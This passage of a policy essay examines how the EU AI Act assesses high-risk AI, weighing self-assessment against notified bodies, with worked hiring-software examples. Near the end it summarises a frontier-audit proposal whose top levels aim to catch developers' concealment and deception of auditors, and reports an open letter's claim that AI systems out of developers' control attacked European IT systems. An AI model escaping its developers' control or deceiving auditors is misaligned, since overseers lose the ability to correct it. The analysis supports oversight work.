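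The notified body can inspect the trained model and its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, only if it needs to do so for the assessment, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. This access is subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. A tester can feed the stadium software photographs and count its mistakes without opening the model, so these limits matter mainly for faults that appear only under rare conditions, which the tester may never try.

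If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions. The notified body then audits the company periodically to check that it still applies its approved procedures. Annex VII sets no interval between these audits. The company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI, and they may test certified systems again.

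### Certificates, refusals and appeals

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, each requiring a reassessment.

A notified body that finds a system non-compliant must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A company that licenses its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it on its own.

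If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the notified body sets. It informs the other notified bodies and the national authority responsible for them of refusals and withdrawals, so a provider would struggle to hide a refusal from the next assessor it approached.

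Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate. It does not specify who may appeal or who hears the appeal. The stadium company could presumably appeal against a refusal, but it is unclear whether a supporters' group could challenge an approval.

### Police systems and emergencies

Providers can choose their notified body unless they sell to police, immigration or asylum authorities, or to EU institutions. In those cases, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

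The exception changes who assesses a system under Annex VII, but not when Annex VII applies. A provider of face identification systems for the police could still choose internal control if it had fully applied harmonised standards. Most other high-risk AI for the police, such as software that evaluates evidence, falls under internal control. Where the exception applies, the authority that approved a system before its sale must later supervise its use, and may have to find fault with its own decision. Outsiders will have little information about these systems, because they appear only in a non-public part of the EU database.

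Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority permit the sale of a specific system in its country before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the requirements, even though the assessment meant to establish this is unfinished.

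The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. Otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may use an AI system that nobody has yet assessed, as long as they request permission while using it or soon after. If someone's life is in imminent danger, for example, the police could use such a system to search recorded video for a kidnapped child. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard all the results. AI in regulated products follows the emergency rules of the product law instead.

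### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 of the Act defines this as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 mentions a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance. The duty applies even if the provider sells no more copies and only the existing customer keeps using the system.

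Some AI systems keep learning after they are sold. To avoid repeated assessments, the Act lets the provider determine in advance how such a system and its performance may change. These changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the technical documentation at the time of the initial assessment.

Suppose the CV company improves its tool and plans for it to keep learning from recruiters' decisions, provided the women's shortlisting rate stays between 80% and 125% of the men's. If the women's rate drifts to 84% of the men's, the company needs no new assessment. If it falls to 74%, the change is outside the plan and probably affects compliance, so the company would have to assess the tool again. The company would also have to reassess the tool if it adapted it to select employees for redundancy, because that is a new purpose.

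The company sets these bounds. Under Annex VII, the notified body would see them in the technical file and later decide whether a change required a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the company also decides whether a change requires a new assessment. If it describes its planned changes broadly enough, it could alter the product for years without reassessing it, and an authority would find out only by asking for the file.

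A customer can also trigger a new assessment. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and has to carry out internal control on software it did not build. The Digital Omnibus lists the help the original provider must give in such cases, including adequate documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then have to assess a system it knows very little about.

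### The gaps that product law leaves

The legislators explained in recital 124 that they relied on existing product procedures to spare companies a duplicate assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS, examined how this affects protection. DAkkS checks the competence of organisations that assess others. For each product law concerned, they recorded which procedures it allows for each type of product.

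Most of these laws combine standard modules lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. In module B, a notified body examines a product type, and in module C, which always accompanies B, the manufacturer ensures that its products match that type. Module H relies on an assessment of the manufacturer's quality system, and its variant H1 adds an examination of the design. Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles H1. Jacobs and colleagues found H1 in only two of the product laws, those on lifts and cableways, so most AI in products will go through a procedure that lawmakers designed without AI in mind.

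Their main objection is that several modules, including B, C, F and G, involve no audit of the quality management system. They argue that a single inspection can't settle the matter when a system keeps learning, or when nobody can fully predict its behaviour. The assessor also needs to know how the company handles changes and unexpected behaviour. Under the original Act, a manufacturer using modules B and C could sell high-risk AI without an outside audit of its quality management system.

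The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have made such an audit compulsory, but it also deleted the provisions on examining the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem, because an assessor could then approve the organisation under module H without examining the AI itself.

The article was completed before legislators settled the final text, which meets both objections. The adopted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII. It also keeps the provisions on examining the documentation, access to data, extra tests, access to the model and retraining. Where a notified body takes part, it must now examine both the company and the product. The requirements are less clear where a manufacturer relies on harmonised standards and uses no notified body, because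 the parts of Annex VII that now apply describe a notified body's work.

The final text also largely settles that products can count as high-risk even if their manufacturers can avoid a third-party assessment by following standards, because it expressly provides for high-risk products whose manufacturers use that option. Jacobs and colleagues argued for this interpretation. A strict reading of the condition that the product law must require a third-party assessment would exclude many toys, boats and machines.

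Jacobs and colleagues' criticism of the exemption for custom-made medical devices still stands. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts these devices from third-party assessment, even when they are classified as dangerous, except for implants in class III, the highest risk class. AI in the exempt devices is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so its maker doesn't have to use a notified body or meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions which could cause death or irreversible harm. They called for an urgent correction, which the Digital Omnibus did not make. They don't say how many products this affects, but it may be few, because a custom-made device is made to a written prescription for a particular patient.

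A broader objection also remains, which is that the AI Act relies on existing product laws to determine which products are risky, and most of those laws do not cover whether adding AI makes a product more dangerous. A product that needed no outside assessment before AI was added usually needs none afterwards. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the category further. For example, a product that needs a third-party assessment only because of radio interference no longer qualifies unless the interference affects health or safety.

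The article may favour outside assessment because of the business interests of its writers' employer, but anyone can check the gaps it describes against the text of the law. It also concludes that the accreditation standards for notified bodies under the product laws are generally adequate for AI as well.

The assessment route for medical devices may still change. The European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, from which the Digital Omnibus moved machinery.

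### New rules for the assessors

A notified body for medical devices needs a separate designation under the AI Act, which confirms that it is competent to assess AI systems. To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, Article 43(3) lets those notified under the product laws assess the AI requirements in the meantime, if their existing notification covered certain conditions on independence, competence and staff. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

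Recital 18 of the European Union's amending regulation describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the duties for AI in products begin only on 2 August 2028, about six months after the power would end. On that reading, the power helps only manufacturers that seek an assessment early, and a notified body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 might be unable to certify any high-risk AI. Article 43 itself sets a deadline only for the application, so the power could also be read as lasting longer.

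The Digital Omnibus is also meant to speed up designation. Where the product law provides for it, an organisation can submit one application and go through one joint procedure for both that law and the AI Act. An organisation already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

A new Annex XIV defines what each notified body may assess, using one set of codes for product laws, one for types of biometric system, and one for technologies. To assess AI that reads scans, a notified body would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for systems that process images and video. To assess the stadium software, it would need the image and video code and the one for remote biometric identification.

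Some technology codes are much broader than others. Conventional machine learning has five codes, while a single code covers all generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. Another covers every emerging technology without its own code, and the annex lists AI agents under it. A notified body could therefore hold the right code for a product but have little experience with similar products. The Commission can add or split codes as the technology develops.

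Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the third-party assessment of two kinds of system under its supervision. The first is a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, and the second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind excludes AI in regulated products, and Annex III requires third-party assessment only for biometrics. The rule will therefore mainly affect biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition tool that a large AI developer builds on its own model.

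The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the testing to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf; the AI Office will not do it itself. The provider therefore appears to lose the right to choose its assessor, although it still pays the notified body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect if the notified body performs badly.

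## The case for letting developers assess themselves

Supporters of internal control can accept that hiring software may cause harm, and accept every requirement in Articles 9 to 15, and still think the company that built the software should be the one to check it. The Commission took roughly this position when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year after leaning towards outside assessors in its White Paper.

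### The Commission's reasons

One reason comes from Decision No 768/2008/EC, the EU's template for product legislation, which states that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to carry out the conformity assessment. This advantage is probably larger for AI than for toys. The engineers at the CV company know which datasets they discarded, which professions gave odd results and what they changed the week before release, but an outsider learns most of this only if the engineers wrote it down.

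According to the template, the manufacturer stays responsible for the assessment even when a notified body takes part, so its better knowledge is a reason for it to do the work but does not justify leaving the work unchecked. Engineers also lack some of the knowledge they need. To judge whether a shortlisting ratio of 0.70 is acceptable, they have to understand equality law and recruitment as well as their own code.

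The Commission's other reason was that few people knew how to audit AI. Its 2021 proposal described internal checks combined with strong enforcement after the sale as a reasonable solution because regulation was at an early stage, the industry was very innovative and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Recital 125 of the final Act makes a similar point about certifiers, whose experience is in product safety. That experience does not obviously help them judge whether software discriminates against women, for example.

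Both texts describe a temporary shortage, so they support letting developers assess themselves through internal control while it lasts, but not necessarily afterwards.

### Fines as a substitute for an outsider

The Commission expected enforcement to discourage false declarations. Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, the fine is up to €7.5 million or 1%. A group with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaching its duties, so its managers have good reason to check the technical file before signing the declaration.

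For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. With a turnover of €2 million, the CV company would face a fine of at most €60,000. If its managers think there is a 2% chance that an authority will ever inspect the file and find fault with it, the expected fine is at most €1,200, probably less than a few days of an engineer's time would cost. The authority could also order the company to withdraw its only product, and rejected applicants could sue under equality law. But both also depend on somebody discovering the problem, so more frequent inspections would probably deter small companies better than higher fines.

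Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that would carry out these inspections. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid model in which the member states and the Commission share enforcement. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, so the Commission cannot simply step in when an authority is slow.

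The Commission needs more staff for its own share of the work. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. Those tasks include running a test programme for new systems and supervising AI systems that large developers build on their own models.

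No authority has yet fined anyone for a false declaration about a high-risk system, because the duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The deterrence argument is therefore still a prediction, and it depends on authorities that many countries were late to set up.

### Speed and the complaints of industry

Software companies have a further reason to prefer internal control because their products can change often. A toy may stay the same for years, while a company that makes CV-screening software might release a new version every month. If the company discovered that its tool was marking down applicants with career breaks, it would want to fix the fault that week. Waiting for an outside assessor could delay the fix and prolong the kind of harm that assessment is supposed to prevent.

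The Act already avoids much of the delay that outside assessment could cause. Only a substantial modification requires a new assessment, and changes the provider described in advance do not count as one. Providers would therefore wait for an assessor mainly when making large, unplanned changes, which are also the most likely to introduce new faults.

Trade associations have complained a great deal about timing. The EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper on behalf of European AI start-ups and smaller companies, called the Act's timetable "quite ambitious" and said that all the harmonised standards were unlikely to be ready in time. The German AI association KIBV (2026) welcomed the Commission's plan to make the start of the high-risk duties conditional on the availability of standards and other support. These complaints also apply to companies that assess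 themselves, which may need standards more because no outside assessor will tell them what "appropriate accuracy" means.

The final Digital Omnibus set fixed dates. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considered the EU's wider simplification of its digital rules too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

### The view that the Act demands too much

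Some critics object to the requirements themselves. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo accuses the EU of overregulation and of demanding too much of high-risk systems. Raposo does not discuss self-assessment as such. But a company under internal control has to meet the same requirements as one assessed by a notified body, so if they are excessive, letting companies check themselves will not solve the problem.

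Raposo thinks the Digital Omnibus mostly postponed deadlines and left design faults in place. The harmonised standards, for example, are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, but Raposo expects a standard that works in one to be close to meaningless in another. A start-up that does not know which assessment rules apply to its product may be just as unsure at the new deadline.

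Raposo also doubts that complex and uncertain rules protect people's fundamental rights better, because companies and authorities will apply them inconsistently and the companies with the most lawyers, money and time will cope best. A large recruitment platform can pay specialists to justify a shortlisting ratio, while a competitor with eight employees may leave the market even if its software is fairer.

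This is a serious objection to vague rules, but it also weakens the case for internal control. If a start-up cannot work out what the law requires, it is poorly placed to certify that it has complied. Clearer and more specific requirements could address Raposo's complaints with either kind of assessor. The essay also gives no figures for how many companies have left the market or given up a product because of the Act, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

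Regulatory sandboxes were meant to help companies in this position by letting them build and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, and get advice before assessing themselves. Raposo expects few to volunteer, because participants remain liable for any harm they cause and get no tax relief or similar reward, although those that follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from administrative fines. The Digital Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open their first sandbox, a year later than planned. It also provided for an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies, which may help the ones that can't afford advisers.

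### How many assessors exist

Very few notified bodies, and possibly none, have been designated under the AI Act so far. *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of them, but an organisation must go through several steps before it can be listed.

The testing company DEKRA, for example, announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) that it had become the first certification body officially accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. Accreditation confirms an organisation's competence but does not allow it to issue certificates under the Act. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that only notified bodies may do that, and that a body becomes one when its country officially tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the body.

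After the legislators agreed on the postponement, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. If that timetable is right for all assessors, none will be fully designated by the end of 2026. They would then have about a year and a half to obtain designation and assess every AI medical device that needs a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline and thinks late standards will make each assessment more complicated.

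According to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, the association had also warned in October 2025 that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the Act. Its members may overstate the difficulty because they would benefit from an easier designation procedure. But they are also paid for assessments and gain little by advertising that they cannot keep up. The interim power for existing product assessors, which the Digital Omnibus clarified, should ease the shortage for medical AI, at least for manufacturers who apply early.

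Hiring, credit and education have no comparable group of existing assessors. If the legislators had required a notified body in all eight areas of Annex III from December 2027, many providers would probably have had nobody to apply to. Supporters of internal control are therefore right about capacity for the next year or two.

### The queue for medical device certificates

A recent EU law sent more products to outside assessors than they could handle. The Medical Devices Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, tightened the requirements for devices and made the existing assessors, called notified bodies, apply for a new designation. It also reclassified much medical software that manufacturers had previously assessed themselves, so that a notified body had to assess it. Most devices with certificates under the old rules needed new ones by May 2024.

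In January 2023, the Commission proposed to extend that deadline and published figures on the backlog. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and had issued 1,990 certificates. About 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued around 7,000 new ones by May 2024, about a third of the number expiring.

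Parliament and the Council agreed to the extension in March 2023 because they feared hospitals would run short of devices. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices now have until the end of 2027, and those of most other devices until the end of 2028, if they applied in time and meet other conditions. The notified bodies were only part of the problem. Manufacturers had submitted far fewer applications than there were expiring certificates, which suggests that many had waited too long.

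Medical devices are an imperfect comparison for AI. The Medical Devices Regulation required new certificates for thousands of products already in use, whereas the AI Act largely exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. The first wave of AI assessments should therefore be smaller relative to the market. But the device assessors had decades of experience with medical products, and no notified body has certified a hiring tool under the AI Act.

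The extension kept devices available, but it also had a drawback for patients, because manufacturers could sell many of those devices for several more years without a certificate under the stricter rules. If the EU had started with the riskiest devices and set later dates for the others from the beginning, it might have avoided some of the emergency legislation, since manufacturers would have known their deadlines earlier.

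### What compliance costs and what checking costs

Complaints about the price of assessment often combine the expense of meeting the requirements with the expense of using an outside assessor. The CV company has to test for bias, write the technical file and maintain a quality management system whoever assesses it. An outside assessor would add a fee, staff time to answer questions and possibly a wait before the sale. Of these burdens, only the ones an outside assessor adds count in favour of internal control.

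The Commission's 2021 proposal roughly separated the cost of meeting the requirements from the cost of verification. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Users of AI systems would also pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year for staff time spent on human oversight, where the use requires it.

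| Cost to the supplier in the 2021 proposal | Amount | Share of the system's €170,000 value |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
| Both | €9,000–14,500 | 5.3–8.5% |

On these figures, verification could cost from less than half as much as compliance to slightly more. Internal control would not save the whole cost of verification, because a company that checks itself still has to pay the people who do it. The proposal's summary does not give separate costs for internal and independent checks.

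The estimate for an average system also leaves out the quality management system, the largest expense for many small companies. A 2021 study for the Commission by consultants and the think tank CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system pays much less, and one that sells several products can spread the cost. For a start-up with a single hiring tool, though, setting one up could cost more than twenty-five times the highest estimate for verification. Article 17 requires the system under internal control too, so removing the outside assessor would barely reduce the start-up's costs.

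These estimates are out of date, because the Commission made them before legislators settled the final text and before anyone knew what the standards would contain. In 2025 it estimated that the Digital Omnibus could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but this total covers businesses, national administrations and the public across a package of changes, so it gives little idea of what one assessment will cost. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing.

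The Digital Omnibus reduces some of the costs by now letting all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management requirement in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises. For the start-up in the example, this could be worth far more than avoiding a notified body.

### Delay and a gradual start

The legislators postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready on time, even though most Annex III providers need no notified body. Internal control meant the CV company did not have to wait for an assessor, but job applicants were still affected by the delay in the duties.

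The standards may not have justified so much delay. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, which comments on the Commission's draft, the AI policy researcher Laura Caroli points out that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act does legally need an enforcement structure in the member states, so Caroli considers their delays an even more substantial factor. Internal control depends on inspections by that same structure, so member states that were not ready to enforce the duties were also not ready to deter false declarations.

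The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, accepts that standards are unfinished and qualified assessors are scarce, but argues that delay is not a solution. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) illustrate the risk in the meantime with a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. It fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and it keeps no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. Manufacturers can follow AI standards until the Commission adds AI-specific safeguards to machinery law, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

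General machinery law already applies to that forklift, so the worker has some protection but lacks AI-specific safeguards, such as requirements on training data and logs. The harm from a late assessment also depends on the system. A delay could lead to a death if the system controls emergency brakes, but may inconvenience a few employees if it is a scheduling tool.

A shortage of assessors therefore justifies introducing outside assessment gradually, starting with the systems that can do the most damage, but it doesn't justify ruling it out for good. This is partly because the rules themselves affect the supply of assessors. A testing company will hesitate to hire specialists in recruitment software if no provider has to use them. Even in biometrics, where DEKRA has invested, providers may switch to internal control once they can fully apply the missing standards. Assessors will gain some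 experience from medical devices and voluntary audits, but little of it will concern hiring or credit.

Recital 125 limits outside assessment during an "initial phase", but the Act sets no end date for that phase and no target for the number of assessors. Without either, the shortage of assessors that is supposed to justify the limit could last as long as the limit does.

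## The case for requiring an outside assessor

Two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Europe's data protection authorities asked it to drop internal control for nearly all high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they wrote that a third party "must generally" assess high-risk AI before it is sold.

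The authorities wanted outside assessment mainly because nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI. The Commission had started from a similar uncertainty but concluded that developers should do the checking, because few others knew how. The authorities also expected outside assessment to increase legal certainty and public confidence. They acknowledged that EU data protection law requires no such assessment, even for risky uses of personal data, so they were asking for stricter checks on AI developers than on the companies they already supervised.

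The authorities wanted the outside audit to also cover data protection law. Under the final Act, the provider of a system that processes personal data states in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with data protection law. If the provider uses internal control, no outsider checks this statement before the system is sold.

### Who else wants outside assessment

The consumer organisation BEUC took a similar position in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021). It wanted third-party assessment to be the rule for high-risk AI, with self-assessment allowed only for other systems.

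The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, also calls for independent audits in its *Position Paper on European AI Regulation*. It argues that combining harmonised standards with internal control risks shifting regulatory power to private actors and weakening democratic oversight. Sending more systems to notified bodies would only partly address this concern, because those bodies are usually private too.

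TÜV-Verband represents Germany's TÜV companies, which test products such as cars and lifts. Its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), a statement on the final negotiations, called for notified bodies to certify every high-risk system. It argued that only an independent test can rule out a conflict of interest on the provider's side. In written evidence to the German parliament on behalf of the association, Buehler called a provider's own declaration inadequate for high-risk AI.

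The association's members would be paid for many of these tests. Its entry in the German lobby register, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), lists independent testing and notified bodies as a basis of the policy it lobbies for. That financial interest is a good reason to discount its view of how much testing society needs. But BEUC, which has no tests to sell, reached the same conclusion. The data protection authorities would earn no fees either, although they had an institutional interest, because in the same opinion they asked member states to make them the national supervisors of AI.

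### Why a developer's own verdict may mislead

The argument begins with the CV company's incentives, because the company earns nothing from its tool until it declares the tool compliant. If its compliance manager rejects the shortlisting ratio of 0.70, the company pays for the delay and the repairs, whereas accepting the ratio mostly harms women who never learn why they were turned down. Even an honest manager may give her colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

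The company also chooses the measures and the limit. The Act requires it to set thresholds before testing, but under internal control nobody outside sees how many tests it ran. Suppose the tool's true ratio is 0.70 and the company has set a limit of 0.80. In a test with 100 men and 100 women, the tool has roughly a 30% chance of passing by luck. If the company runs three such tests on different applicants, the tool has about a 65% chance of passing at least one. If it passes only the third, the company's engineers might sincerely believe that the two failures came from bad samples, and put only the third test in the file.

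A larger test would solve much of this problem without an outside assessor, but the company also chooses the size of the test. With 1,000 people in each group, the chance of passing by luck falls to about 4%.

Finally, outsiders have little evidence they could use to contradict the company. The EU database will include the declaration of conformity and, for most systems, the instructions for use. A journalist could read there that the tool finds 75% of qualified applicants of either sex, but would not see the test data, the earlier results or the measures on which the tool looked worse. The complete file goes only to an authority that asks for it.

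Fines are unlikely to make up for this, because rejected applicants, who are best placed to notice a fault in hiring software, see only their own cases.

### Hiring software compared with lifts

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the Act requires a notified body to assess AI in some toys but leaves hiring and education systems to internal control. Supporters of outside assessment consider this backwards, or at least hard to justify.

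When a lift stops between floors, the passengers know at once, and the owner has good reason to complain to the manufacturer. Mistakes by a CV-screening tool are harder to notice. A woman whom the tool wrongly rejects gets the same polite email as every other rejected applicant, and she isn't the software company's customer. The employer is the customer, but it may fill the post with someone good and never notice a problem.

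Similarly, a bank finds out which borrowers fail to repay, but never which rejected applicants would have repaid. Software that wrongly rejects reliable applicants can therefore look successful in the bank's own records for years. A welfare agency even saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, unless the claimant appeals, and people who need benefits often have little time or money for an appeal.

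These faults can also repeat on a large scale. If hundreds of employers use the same tool, an applicant may meet the same error with each of them. In 2021 the EDPB and EDPS called it a blind spot that the draft Act did not mention the individuals whom AI systems affect. An outside assessor could give those people some representation before a system is sold, when they cannot yet know that it will judge them.

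The comparison between lifts and hiring software has limits. A falling lift can kill, while an applicant rejected by software can apply elsewhere. Lift inspectors also have long experience and established tests for parts such as brakes and cables, and assessors of hiring software have neither the experience nor comparable tests. Hiring software may need outside review as much as lifts do, but for now outside assessors would probably review it less well than inspectors review lifts.

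### More notified bodies and more public information

The EU could extend outside assessment without renegotiating the whole Act. Article 43(6) lets the Commission apply Annex VII, or parts of it, to the seven areas of Annex III that now use internal control. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. In *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), the German engineering association VDE says the power covers systems whose providers apply no harmonised standards or common specifications. That would match the rule for biometrics, but Article 43(6) contains no such condition.

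The Commission must first consider the record of internal control and the capacity of notified bodies. Notified bodies are short of capacity for now. The record will be hard to judge because no provider will have to complete internal control before December 2027, and after that companies will keep most of the evidence on how well it works private.

More public information would make the record easier to judge. The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus proposed to drop registration for systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. BEUC defended the registration duties in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as did civil rights and consumer groups in an *Open Letter* that Amnesty International published. The final law kept the duty. Without it, outsiders would often not know that a provider had exempted its own system.

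Registration shows that a system exists, but not how it performed in tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure for developers of the most capable AI. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the complete audit report, while the public would get a summary with the sensitive parts removed. For hiring software, a useful summary would include each group's results on every measure the assessor tried.

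### Audits of frontier developers

The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for general-purpose models. The provider of a model with systemic risk evaluates the model itself and reports to the AI Office, so supporters of outside assessment see much the same problem with these models, but with larger possible harms.

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify frontier AI developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential information, and to compare those developers' practices with the relevant rules and standards. They define a frontier system as one whose performance is at most a year behind the best. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if the developer never releases it. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction.

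The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors should be able to detect | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Auditors query several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the safeguards | Possible already |
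| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
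| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is worth knowing, but they would have taken most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check whether managers followed its release procedure. They could still miss a secret training run or a well-planned fraud.

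Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Current practice is close to the bottom of the scale because, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted in April, outside evaluators can usually only query a model, not examine its inner workings.

Audit findings would also be conditional and would lapse when a key assumption no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. For products that change every few weeks, this seems better than the AI Act's certificates, which can last for years unless the product changes substantially.

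Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and one works for the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest similar to TÜV-Verband's. But they also state what each level would fail to detect, which people selling audits have little reason to do.

### The open letter of November 2026

In November 2026, the civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous abilities for cyberattacks, and that AI systems out of their developers' control had attacked European IT systems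 that year.

The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including declarations about evaluation results and the use of computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power, so a developer that understated the figure might avoid the extra duties. The AI Office would need records from the data centres to discover this, since prompting the finished model would not reveal it.

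They also asked the Commission to enforce the existing rules fully, if necessary by fining providers or removing models from the market. The Commission has had the legal power to do this since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission may be limited more by staff than by its legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 people.

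More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena argues that providers still partly define what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The CV company makes a similar choice when it sets its limit. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without telling providers how to decide.

Outside checks on frontier AI have support well beyond campaign groups. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, so public officials would do the checking instead of private auditors. Supporters of these proposals need not also support requiring notified bodies to assess hiring software, where an individual mistake does less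 damage and there are far more products to check.

### More than a second signature?

Even if the whole argument about incentives is right, an outside assessor might not help. If the CV company had to use a notified body, that body would read the same technical file and find the same ratio of 0.70, with the company's reasons for a limit of 0.65. The Act sets no minimum ratio that the body could use to overrule the company, and Annex VII lets the body issue a certificate without running the software if it trusts the test report. Job applicants would gain little from a second approval based on the same evidence.

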